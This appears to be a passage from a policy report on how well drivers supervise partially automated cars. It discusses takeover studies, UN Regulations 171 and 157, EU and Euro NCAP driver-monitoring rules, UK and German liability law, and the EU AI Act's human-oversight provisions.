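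Pressing a key after a brief clip is very different from watching a road for 12 seconds, so these results don't excuse a driver who never looked up. They apply more directly to a driver who glances up for a fraction of a second, sees what looks like a normal highway and returns to the map.

### Drivers who looked and still crashed

The experiment most troubling for driver monitoring involved drivers who were watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in the driver's path.

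Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers had also told them about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Yet 21 of 76 drivers, or 28%, crashed into the object while looking at it. The researchers concluded that these drivers had not understood that they needed to act, probably because after half an hour of good performance they expected the car to avoid the object.

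Drivers on a test track may assume that the organisers will not let them get hurt, and some may reasonably see no need to swerve around a garbage bag. The 28% is therefore not an estimate of how often drivers would hit a stopped car on a highway. But the result is hard to dismiss, because drivers on a real road may also assume that the car has detected what they have seen. Waiting for it to brake uses up some of the few seconds they need to stop.

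A supervising driver may wait to see whether the car will brake, which someone driving manually has no reason to do. As a result, a supervising driver can watch the road and hold the wheel, as a perfect camera and steering sensor would confirm, and still react too late. This weakens the "attentive driver" standard that investigators use.

### Successful takeovers on real roads

Crash files give a gloomy picture partly because they leave out the drivers who took over in time. Wang and Zhou provide a large sample of these missing cases, with 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. Each record includes ten seconds of video and vehicle data before and after the automation switched off. About two-thirds of the takeovers involved the manufacturer's own driver assistance, and most of the rest involved openpilot, a system that owners can install themselves.

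Many of these takeovers were routine, such as braking for a red light. The researchers set those aside and examined 6,206 in which the car was keeping its lane or following traffic. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off. The typical gap was only 0.08 seconds, and it depends partly on how each system is designed to switch off. Still, drivers often intervened without waiting for the car to hand over control.

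In 2,031 cases, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the switch. The situation typically took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter of cases were still unresolved after five seconds. These findings help correct the stopping formula, which assumes that the driver brakes at full force as soon as the reaction time ends.

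Drivers also rarely braked as hard as the formula assumes. Even in cases that reviewers labelled as rapid closing on a vehicle ahead, the median peak deceleration was 3.3 m/s², and only 17% exceeded 5 m/s². Many of these drivers probably did not need to brake harder, but 40% of these cases reached a time to collision below two seconds, so some of the successful takeovers were close calls.

In about 30% of the rapid-closing cases, the vehicle ahead was plainly visible in the video, but the recorded sensor data showed it late, inconsistently or not at all. Wang and Zhou caution that this does not establish which part of the car was at fault. Still, the mismatch suggests that human supervision sometimes makes up for the kind of failure that killed people in the NTSB's cases.

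The best-known evidence that drivers can stay vigilant is a 2019 Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study by Lex Fridman and colleagues, who recorded Tesla owners on ordinary trips. The drivers used Autopilot a good deal, but the researchers concluded that trust in the system had not stopped them from catching its mistakes. The study challenges the idea that a supervising driver is bound to become complacent, and its subjects were real owners, who had much more to lose than volunteers in a simulator.

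But the MIT researchers identified difficult situations largely from moments when drivers had switched Autopilot off, so they could easily have missed hazards that a driver never noticed. The wider MIT project has recorded 122 people over 511,000 miles, according to Wang and Zhou. US traffic kills somewhat more than one person per 100 million miles, so even a sample of that size would be unlikely to include a fatal lapse. The NTSB also cites later research using the project's data, among other work, as evidence of longer glances away from the road.

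The optimistic and pessimistic findings can therefore both be right. Suppose drivers catch 999 of every 1,000 dangerous failures. Almost any study would find them vigilant, but if a fleet of cars produced a million such failures a year, drivers would miss 1,000. To estimate how often drivers catch failures, researchers would need to count both the failures drivers caught and those they missed under the same conditions. Among these cases, the Mountain View log is the closest to such a count, with two steering errors caught and one missed.

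### What crash rates add

Crash rates avoid part of this problem because they cover a whole fleet, including drivers who never had to intervene. The best evidence is still the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's finding that Level 2 did not lower crash rates. The comparison covered Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, and accounted for differences in headlights and visibility. The institute concluded that Level 2 was mainly a convenience feature.

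That finding does not show that drivers supervise badly. Level 2 might prevent some crashes by holding the lane and keeping a safe distance, while causing about as many by making drivers less attentive. Or it might have little effect either way.

NHTSA's crash reports cannot be used to calculate a crash rate because they omit the miles driven, and their count of crashes is probably incomplete. Ford submitted only 35 reports of Level 2 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025, and at most two of them came from data its cars transmitted. The NTSB believes such crashes are likely underreported.

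## Vehicle rules that measure attention or shift responsibility

If people supervise cars less reliably than the law assumes, lawmakers can either try to make them watch the road or stop requiring them to. Some existing laws keep the driver responsible at all times and specify how the car must check that the driver is watching. Others let the driver look away, hold a company responsible for how the car drives, and require the driver to take over only after a transition demand, a request to do so within a set time.

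### How UN Regulation 171 measures attention

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, has the most detailed rules for keeping a responsible driver attentive. It comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments agree on common vehicle standards. In countries that apply these standards, an authority must approve a new model before the manufacturer can sell it. Manufacturers certify their own cars in the United States, so the regulation does not bind them there.

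Regulation 171 requires cars with Level 2 systems to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Drivers count as visually disengaged when their eyes or head point away from every area that matters for driving at that moment. The manufacturer decides which areas matter but cannot include the dashboard or instrument panel.

The table shows the latest times at which a car must respond to a driver who looks away and ignores every warning. The distances assume 75 mph, roughly the San Antonio driver's speed.

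| Seconds since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Display a request to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration | 550 feet |
| 8 | Intensify the request, always with a sound or vibration | 880 feet |
| 13 | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 1,430 feet |
| 18 | Begin a safe stop | 1,980 feet |

In San Antonio, the stopped Honda was in clear view for 12 seconds. A driver who looked away just as it appeared would have received the first warning with seven seconds left, enough time to stop. The second would have come with four seconds left, enough only for someone who reacts quickly. The last two steps would have come too late, and are more useful for a driver who has fallen asleep on a clear road.

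The regulation is less precise about repeated short looks away, which were the main problem in San Antonio. A look at the road must last at least 0.2 seconds to count as renewed attention, or longer if the situation calls for it. Ford uses the same minimum. Manufacturers must also have a strategy for drivers who keep glancing away, such as requiring a longer look at the road or warning them immediately. Ford's timer alone would probably not meet this requirement. But the regulation sets no numerical threshold for the strategy, so a lot depends on what the approval authority accepts.

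Other provisions address weaknesses that the US crashes exposed. Tesla's software could recognise roads that Autosteer was not designed for, but it kept steering on them. Under Regulation 171, a system that detects it is outside its declared limits must stop assisting and notify the driver. However, the manufacturer declares those limits and could declare wider ones if it persuades the authority that they are safe.

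Ford let drivers set their cars to exceed the speed limit by up to 20 mph. Regulation 171 bans any such standing margin. It also requires the car to lower its maximum speed when the limit drops, although the manufacturer may let the driver reject the change.

The lockout rule is weak. A car does not have to block the driver from reactivating the system until inattention has led it to begin a safe stop more than once, and the lockout can end the next time the driver starts the car. Tesla's lockout was stricter, taking effect after three warnings, but George McGee was still locked out 23 times in three months.

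The original regulation also requires hands on the wheel, but UNECE has been relaxing this. A first series of amendments allows cars to omit the request to hold the wheel, and Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that BMW became the first manufacturer in Germany to win approval for a hands-off system under the regulation. In January 2026 a UNECE working party endorsed a second series and sent it to a vote that June. The second series would allow hands-off driving on motorways and let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation.

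According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, China's representative asked at that meeting whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the group drafting the amendments did not answer the question, replying instead that each series added new uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies. Norway welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but worried that the new features would bring Level 2 too close to automated driving. Its concern seems reasonable, since each new feature gives the driver less to do but does not reduce the duty to watch.

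### The EU's distraction warning

Since 7 July 2026, the EU has also required all new cars and vans to have a distraction warning for ordinary driving, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), a car travelling at 50 km/h (31 mph) or more must warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. Either limit can be extended by up to 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions that the manufacturer has declared.

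"Down" means at least 30 degrees below eye level, which includes the driver's lap and much of the centre console. It excludes the windscreen and a 10-degree border around it. A phone held at the top of the steering wheel, a position investigators tested after the Philadelphia crash, could fall outside the area the car must monitor.

The driver can switch the warning off, though it comes back on at the next start. The car may also switch it off while a Level 2 system is running, if that system has suitable monitoring of its own. As a result, someone steering by hand on a motorway gets a warning after looking at their lap for 3.5 seconds, but the original Regulation 171 allows five seconds when the car is steering. People tend to look away for longer when the car is steering, so the shorter limit would make more sense there. However, Regulation 171 covers looking away in any direction and requires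 the car to stop eventually, while the distraction warning only continues until the driver looks up.

Other countries are likely to follow the EU's approach. In March 2026 UNECE's forum adopted a UN regulation based on the EU rule by 35 votes to none.

### Euro NCAP's criteria and the San Antonio glances

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, has set stricter criteria that manufacturers follow voluntarily to earn points. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) defines a long distraction as a single look away from the road lasting three to four seconds. A short distraction is usually a total of ten seconds looking away within any 30 seconds. The count ends when the driver looks at the road for long enough to "fully interpret the road situation".

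The protocol does not fix how long that look must be, and Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) has laboratories use the reset time that the manufacturer declares. The longest of the San Antonio driver's last three looks at the road lasted 0.4 seconds. All three would have been long enough under Ford's reset time of 0.2 seconds, but none would have been under a reset time of two seconds.

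Euro NCAP runs these checks with lane centering off and grades assisted driving separately, but its criteria can still be applied to the San Antonio record. In the last five seconds before impact, the driver's longest look away was 1.6 seconds, too short to count as a long distraction. The two earlier looks that triggered Ford's alerts would have counted, because each lasted five seconds. A car that met the criterion would have warned him one to two seconds sooner each time, so the second warning would have come nine or ten seconds before impact instead of eight.

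The ten-second criterion is harder to apply. He looked away for four of the last five seconds, but a five-second record is too short to show a total of ten. The NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, which is well over the limit. But he was looking at the road for the other 10 to 16 seconds, and no detailed record shows how most of that time was divided up.

If the driver never looked at the road long enough to restart the count, it would have reached ten seconds by Ford's second alert, which came eight seconds before the crash. If he took one long look just after that alert, the count would have been at four seconds when he hit the Honda, and he would have received no further warning. He therefore probably exceeded Euro NCAP's limit, but the data do not show that a system built to that limit would have warned him again in time.

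Euro NCAP also awards points for a response that doesn't depend on the driver, in which the car makes its collision warning or emergency braking more sensitive within one second of the driver looking away. The San Antonio driver's last three looks at the screen each lasted at least a second. The added sensitivity could be more useful than another chime, but only if the car can detect the obstacle, and Euro NCAP checks the feature only at speeds up to about 50 mph.

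The phone tests also leave out a phone held directly between the driver's eyes and the road, so a car could pass and still miss one there. They place a phone in front of the windscreen only to the left or right of the driver's central view, and the highest positions they test on the steering wheel are on either side of twelve o'clock.

### What US federal rules require

No US federal standard sets performance requirements for driver monitoring in Level 2 cars. The NTSB noted in March 2026 that Euro NCAP and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety already had stricter tests, while NHTSA was still researching how well monitoring prevents distraction. Federal rules also don't require cars to record what their automation was doing before a crash.

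A manufacturer could therefore sell a car in the United States with Ford's 0.2-second reset without breaking any specific rule on driver monitoring. NHTSA could still seek a recall, but usually only after people had been hurt.

### Objections to measuring attention

The European Transport Safety Council, a Brussels non-profit, objects to the whole approach. In its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), automation specialist Frank Mütze complains that the human "remains 100% legally responsible" while the car does more of the driving. He says that having people monitor a machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second is "a recipe for disaster". The group adds that eye tracking cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about something else.

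UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to Regulation 171 that current monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". This matters because 28% of drivers in the test-track experiment crashed while looking at the obstacle. But this limitation is a stronger argument against relying on cameras alone than against having them. Several of the drivers who died or killed someone were not looking at the road at all, and a good camera can detect that.

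Nuisance alerts are a more practical problem. Drivers will learn to ignore or switch off a chime that sounds when they check a mirror or glance at the speedometer. Regulators have to choose between missing some distracted drivers and annoying many attentive ones, who may then get no benefit from the alerts when they do become distracted.

The EU requires manufacturers to minimize false alarms but lets drivers disable the warning. Euro NCAP does not allow drivers to switch monitoring off with a single button press. Its testers note irrelevant alerts on public roads, and it may withhold points if drivers are likely to find a system unacceptable.

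Euro NCAP also makes a riskier concession for cars that both warn distracted drivers and adjust their safety systems when the driver is distracted. Once the driver has acknowledged the first distraction warning, such a car may suppress further ones for the rest of the journey. The San Antonio driver looked up after his first alert and was distracted again within half a minute. If looking up counted as an acknowledgement, a car could meet the Euro NCAP criteria without giving him the second alert.

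### Letting the driver look away

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, in force since January 2021, covers Level 3 automated lane keeping systems and doesn't require the driver to watch the road while the system is on. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the top speed to 130 km/h (81 mph) and allowed lane changes. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, explains that the system performs the driving task "instead of the driver" on motorway-type roads.

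The driver must stay in the seat, belted and available to take over. When the system nears its limits, it issues a transition demand. UNECE requires the car to suspend anything the driver is watching on its built-in screen at that moment, which removes one reason to delay taking over.

The driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond. If the driver doesn't, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing to a stop. It may begin sooner if it has a severe fault. Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, but the automatic stop matters more. A Level 2 driver who misses a hazard may have no backup, whereas a car approved under Regulation 157 must keep driving during the ten seconds and then stop itself.

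In June 2026, UNECE's forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules set common safety requirements and a shared method for checking compliance. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but cautioned against treating them as "definitive validation of this technology".

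### What the human still owes in Germany and the UK

UN regulations govern the car, but national law governs what the person inside may do. Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has let the driver of a car with this kind of automation turn away from the traffic and the controls. But the driver must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay when the system requests it, or when the driver realises, or should realise from obvious circumstances, that the system can no longer work as intended. The Act does not set a number of seconds for either case.

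The duty to notice obvious circumstances is in tension with the permission to look away. A driver reading a report can reasonably be expected to notice a siren or a violent swerve, but probably not faded lane markings. A court would have to decide what is obvious to a driver who was legally allowed to look away.

Germany extended the idea in 2021 by allowing vehicles with no driver in approved areas, under the "technical supervision" of a person who may be somewhere else. That person must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but does not have to watch every trip continuously. This job is much narrower than supervising a Level 2 car, and a person can more plausibly do it.

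The UK draws the clearest line between the human's responsibility and the company's. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as a person who is in the car and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorised self-driving feature is on. That person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives.

British drivers cannot rely on the immunity until these sections take effect. The sections were not in force when the Act became law in May 2024, and the government said in 2025 that it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

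The user-in-charge still has duties, including keeping the car roadworthy and resuming control when notified, according to PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing by a transport safety charity that advises Parliament. Under the part of the Act on *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the immunity ends once the car has issued a proper transition demand and the transition period has run out. The person is then liable for how the car drives, even if they have not touched the wheel. These provisions set no standard length for the transition period, which depends on the requirements under which the government authorised that car.

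Every authorised car must also have a company that serves as its "authorised self-driving entity". This company is responsible for how the car drives, and a public register must name it, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a summary by the law firm SHMA. A car that can travel with no user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator. The government's authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances the feature can drive the car, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Tesla let drivers decide where to use Autopilot, but the UK Act would take that decision away from the person in the car. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold or falsify important safety information.

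### The difficulty of resuming control

The main objection to these laws is that a person who has stopped watching may be worse at taking over than one who was supposed to be watching. A driver who looks up from a film has to work out where the other cars are, how fast they are going and why the system is handing back control. The takeover experiments suggest that someone can put their hands on the wheel within ten seconds without being ready to drive.

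The legal deadline takes little account of this. A user-in-charge who is slow to understand the situation becomes liable at the same moment as one who ignored the demand. If the transition period is too short for ordinary people, the Act could make scapegoats of users, which it was meant to prevent. That risk depends largely on whether the authority that sets the period plans for slow responders or average ones.

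The automatic stop answers part of the objection well, because a missed demand need not cause a crash. But a car that stops in a motorway lane endangers everyone behind it, as the deaths in San Antonio and Philadelphia show. Regulation 171 has a similar weakness, because it lets some cars stop where they are. Only cars that can propose or start their own lane changes must be able to move to a slower or emergency lane first, if that is safe.

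Regulation 157 gives the driver ten seconds to take over only if the car detects that it needs help. Autopilot did not detect that it had lost its lane in Mountain View, and a Level 3 system could make the same kind of mistake. The driver might then be no safer than in a Level 2 car, but under the UK Act they would keep their immunity and the company would have to answer for the error. This gives the company a strong reason to find such failures before it puts the car on the road.

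### Who must prove what after a crash

After a Level 2 crash, the driver starts in a weak position because the law already made them responsible for watching. The prosecution can concentrate on whether a careful driver would have reacted. A victim who sues the manufacturer generally has to prove a defect, and the Key Largo plaintiffs needed several experts and four years to do that.

Regulation 171 requires the manufacturer to demonstrate its driver monitoring to an authority before selling the car. That should prevent some bad designs, but it may also help the manufacturer in court, just as compliance with existing standards helped Tesla avoid punitive damages in the Banner case.

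When responsibility shifts to a company, the person's attention matters much less. The UK immunity depends mainly on whether the feature was on, whether the car issued a valid transition demand and whether the transition period had ended. These facts are easier to establish than what somebody was thinking, if an independent investigator can read the car's log. German law requires such cars to store the time and position whenever control passes between the driver and the system or the system requests a takeover. The owner must arrange for the data to be given to others who need it for a legal claim.

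The victim's position varies less than the driver's. In Germany, the registered keeper is generally liable for injuries at every level of automation, whether or not anyone was at fault. The driver is also liable unless they can prove they were not at fault. In Britain, under a 2018 law, the insurer pays when an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, without the victim first having to prove that the software was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the company.

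Some cases would still depend on what a human could have done. Suppose the car puts itself in a dangerous position, the user-in-charge takes over promptly, and the car crashes two seconds later. Under the UK Act, the user-in-charge remains immune for the results of the car's earlier driving, unless their own conduct after taking over fell below that of a "careful and competent driver" and also contributed to the crash. A court would have to work out what such a driver could have done in two seconds, much as the NTSB did in Tempe.

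## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI systems as different as exam-marking programs and medical devices, so it describes in general terms what a human overseer must be able to do and sets no time limit for doing it. UN Regulation 171 can specify that a driver gets five seconds before the first warning because it covers a single task.

These oversight duties apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because people use them for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring or policing. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that an outside body must check under existing EU safety laws. Annex I lists those laws, which cover products such as medical devices and lifts.

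Suppose a bank buys software that scores loan applicants. The software company is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the overseer is a loan officer who can overrule the score.

### Why most of the Act does not apply to cars

A car's driving software can count as high-risk, but most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to it directly. Cars must instead meet the EU's vehicle type-approval law. For products under this and several similar laws, only a few articles of the AI Act apply, as the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, confirms. Articles 14 and 26, the main ones on oversight, are not among them. (The Act does cover AI safety components used to manage road traffic, so the software behind a set of traffic lights can be subject to Article 14 while the cars waiting at them are not.)

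This report therefore compares the crashes with the AI Act only by analogy. If the San Antonio crash had happened in Spain in 2029, no authority could have fined Ford under Article 14.

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems may still reach cars indirectly. They "shall be taken into account" when the Commission writes detailed rules on AI safety components under the vehicle laws, according to *Chapter XIII*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act's final provisions. This clause has applied since 27 July 2026. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the legislators wrote that the sectoral laws would incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

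That obligation is weak, because the Commission could consider Article 14 and decide that existing vehicle rules already do enough. The Omnibus is stricter on machinery, which it moved into the same group as cars. It requires the Commission to add matching AI requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028, whereas cars have no such deadline.

The clause also covers only Articles 8 to 15, which concern how a system is designed and documented. It does not cover Article 26, which specifies what kind of person an employer must put in charge of oversight, so it would not impose that duty on a company that employs safety operators.

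The Omnibus lets member states allow real-world tests of vehicles with high-risk AI if they adopt a framework for the tests. The company must first agree a testing plan with an authority. The framework must include conditions from the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) that require effective oversight of the test by suitably qualified people with the necessary capacity, training and authority. Arizona required nothing comparable of Uber before the Tempe crash.

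Even if the whole Act applied to cars, private drivers would have no duties as deployers, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. The definition could cover a taxi company, but it would exclude George McGee, who was driving home in his own Tesla.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The Omnibus left Article 14 unchanged, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current official wording. The first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. "Effectively" may turn out to be the most demanding word in the article. If a provider supplied a stop button that nobody had time to press, an authority could reasonably conclude that nobody can effectively oversee the system. No court has had to decide this, because the article does not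 apply yet.

Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines by reference to foreseeable human behaviour. If loan officers can be expected to approve scores in bulk when they are busy, the provider cannot design only for officers who read every file.

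Under the third paragraph, oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The software company might make the officer type a reason before accepting a refusal, or it might tell the bank to have a second officer check a sample of refusals. The software would require the typed reason at every bank that buys it, but each bank would have to carry out the sample check itself.

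The fourth paragraph lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do. The examples apply them to the loan officer.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, and detect and address anomalies | Knowing that scores are unreliable for people with a short credit history, and noticing if refusals suddenly double |
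| Stay aware of automation bias | Remembering how easy it is to accept a score without checking it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 40 means a 40% chance of default or a place in a ranking |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approving a loan that the software recommended refusing |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Switching the software off without losing applications that are half processed |

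Article 14 requires the provider to make these things possible, but it does not require the loan officer to do any of them. It also qualifies the whole list with the words "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider may be able to justify giving overseers less when the risks are low.

The item on automation bias is the weakest requirement on the list. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system, but the list does not require it to show that this awareness reduces their reliance. A training slide might satisfy the wording. That would be harder to argue if the provider knew that officers accepted nearly every score, because the first paragraph still requires oversight to be effective.

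The list does not mention how much time the overseer needs. *Recital 73* in the preamble (on artificialintelligenceact.eu), which explains the article's purpose, calls for mechanisms, where appropriate, that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene". A system that warns its overseer too late would fit badly with that aim. But recitals only guide how courts read a law and do not create duties of their own.

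The fifth paragraph adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, typically from a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Unlocking a phone with your face is not remote biometric identification, since the phone only checks that you are who you claim to be.

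The two-person rule is the most concrete oversight rule in the Act, but it does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Those are some of the settings where a false match could do the most damage. Elsewhere, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system, so the safeguard depends heavily on their checking the match separately. If the second person sees that the first has already confirmed it, the second check may add little.

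### What the provider must do before selling the system

Article 14 depends on several duties in the neighbouring articles. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out these duties with the latest changes.

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system exists. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then add controls for the risks that remain. It must also give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training. A provider therefore should not leave a problem to the overseer if it could feasibly have designed the problem out.

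The provider must also test the system before sale, using measures and thresholds set in advance, to ensure that it meets all the requirements in that part of the Act. These include Article 14, so the provider should presumably test whether people can oversee the system as well as whether the software is accurate. The Act does not describe a test of oversight. For the loan software, the provider could sensibly slip some wrong scores into a normal day's work and count how many the officers catch.

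Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, the system's accuracy and its limits, including any known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. A provider whose instructions left out a serious limit, as Ford's manual did with the cruise control's 65 mph cutoff for stationary vehicles, would probably breach this requirement.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system is working, but for most systems the Act does not list what they must contain. A log could therefore show that the loan officer accepted a score without showing how long the officer looked at it. Biometric identification is again the exception, because its logs must identify the people who verified each match. An investigator can use them to check whether two people really did so and who they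 were.

For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own compliance. For example, nobody outside the company that makes loan-scoring software has to check whether a loan officer can oversee the scores, whereas Regulation 171 requires an outside check of a car's driver monitoring.

### What the deployer owes under Article 26

While Article 14 concerns what the overseer receives, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

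A loan officer has little authority if they need a manager's permission to depart from a score and must explain each departure but not each acceptance. Support could reasonably include enough time for each case. But the article sets no maximum workload or minimum training, and it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. If a bank gave one officer 400 applications a day, a regulator would have to argue from the word "necessary" that this was too many.

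The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If the deployer has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system. It must report serious incidents immediately. Banks fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

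Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Some cases take much longer than six months. For example, prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez more than two years after the Tempe crash.

Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance must also assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight. A bank that uses AI to score credit, for example, must write down who will check the scores and how, and that record is useful evidence if the checks are never done.

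The Omnibus weakened a separate duty on training. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers of any AI system to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, so the change does not lower the standard for them.

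### Who can be fined

National authorities can fine a provider or deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for most breaches of these duties, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. The Omnibus extended the lower limit to somewhat larger companies, which it calls small mid-caps. Each member state decides whether, and to what extent, its public authorities can be fined.

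A provider whose system does not allow effective oversight breaches Article 16, which requires providers to meet the design rules, including those in Article 14. A deployer that assigns an untrained overseer breaches Article 26. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including the overseer, may complain to the authority.

The Act imposes no obligations on employees who oversee AI systems. Its penalties apply to "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers, manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. A loan officer who accepts a wrong score without proper scrutiny is not an operator. An overseer who is also the deployer is one, such as a self-employed recruiter who uses AI to rank candidates and checks the rankings herself.

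But the Act does not protect overseers either. An employer can still discipline them, a professional body can strike them off, and a prosecutor can charge them under national criminal law if someone dies. A nurse or loan officer who oversees an AI system gets no immunity under the AI Act comparable to that in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act.

### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For products and safety components under Annex I, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, and that applying the rules without them would have been too costly.

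Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the duties apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before that date, so identical copies sold later are also exempt. If the bank's software goes on sale in November 2027 and its design stays the same, neither the software company nor the bank will have to meet Articles 14 and 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

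This gives providers a reason to release products before the deadline and to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make oversight easier. Still, AI products change quickly, and few companies will want to sell the same version for years.

### Guidelines and standards

The details that Article 14 leaves open will have to come from guidelines and technical standards. The Commission must issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. The Omnibus added the deployer's duties in Article 26 to the topics they must cover, but set no deadline for this part. According to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's briefing, the Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk and on transparency. No Commission guidelines on human oversight are known yet. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline*, a guide to Article 14 by Spain's AI supervisory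 agency, does not bind authorities in other countries.

Standards may matter more than guidelines. Once the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Following it is voluntary, but most companies will probably prefer a checklist to arguing about what Article 14 means by "effectively". The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Article 14 could become quite strict if this standard requires providers to measure how often overseers catch errors. But if it only requires them to document a stop button and a training plan, a system could comply even if nobody supervises it well.

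The people who write the standard therefore have considerable influence over what the law means in practice, and outsiders can see little of their work. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

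### Who pays when oversight fails

Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, and the Act does not give victims a right to compensation. Victims must seek it under other laws. The most important at EU level is the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers older products.

The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It also applies to cars, so the crashes are directly relevant to it. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product whether or not it was careless. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, given how people can reasonably be expected to use it. The directive's preamble gives a machine user's lack of concentration as an example of misuse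 that can be foreseeable. That would support the argument that a manufacturer should have planned for an inattentive driver.

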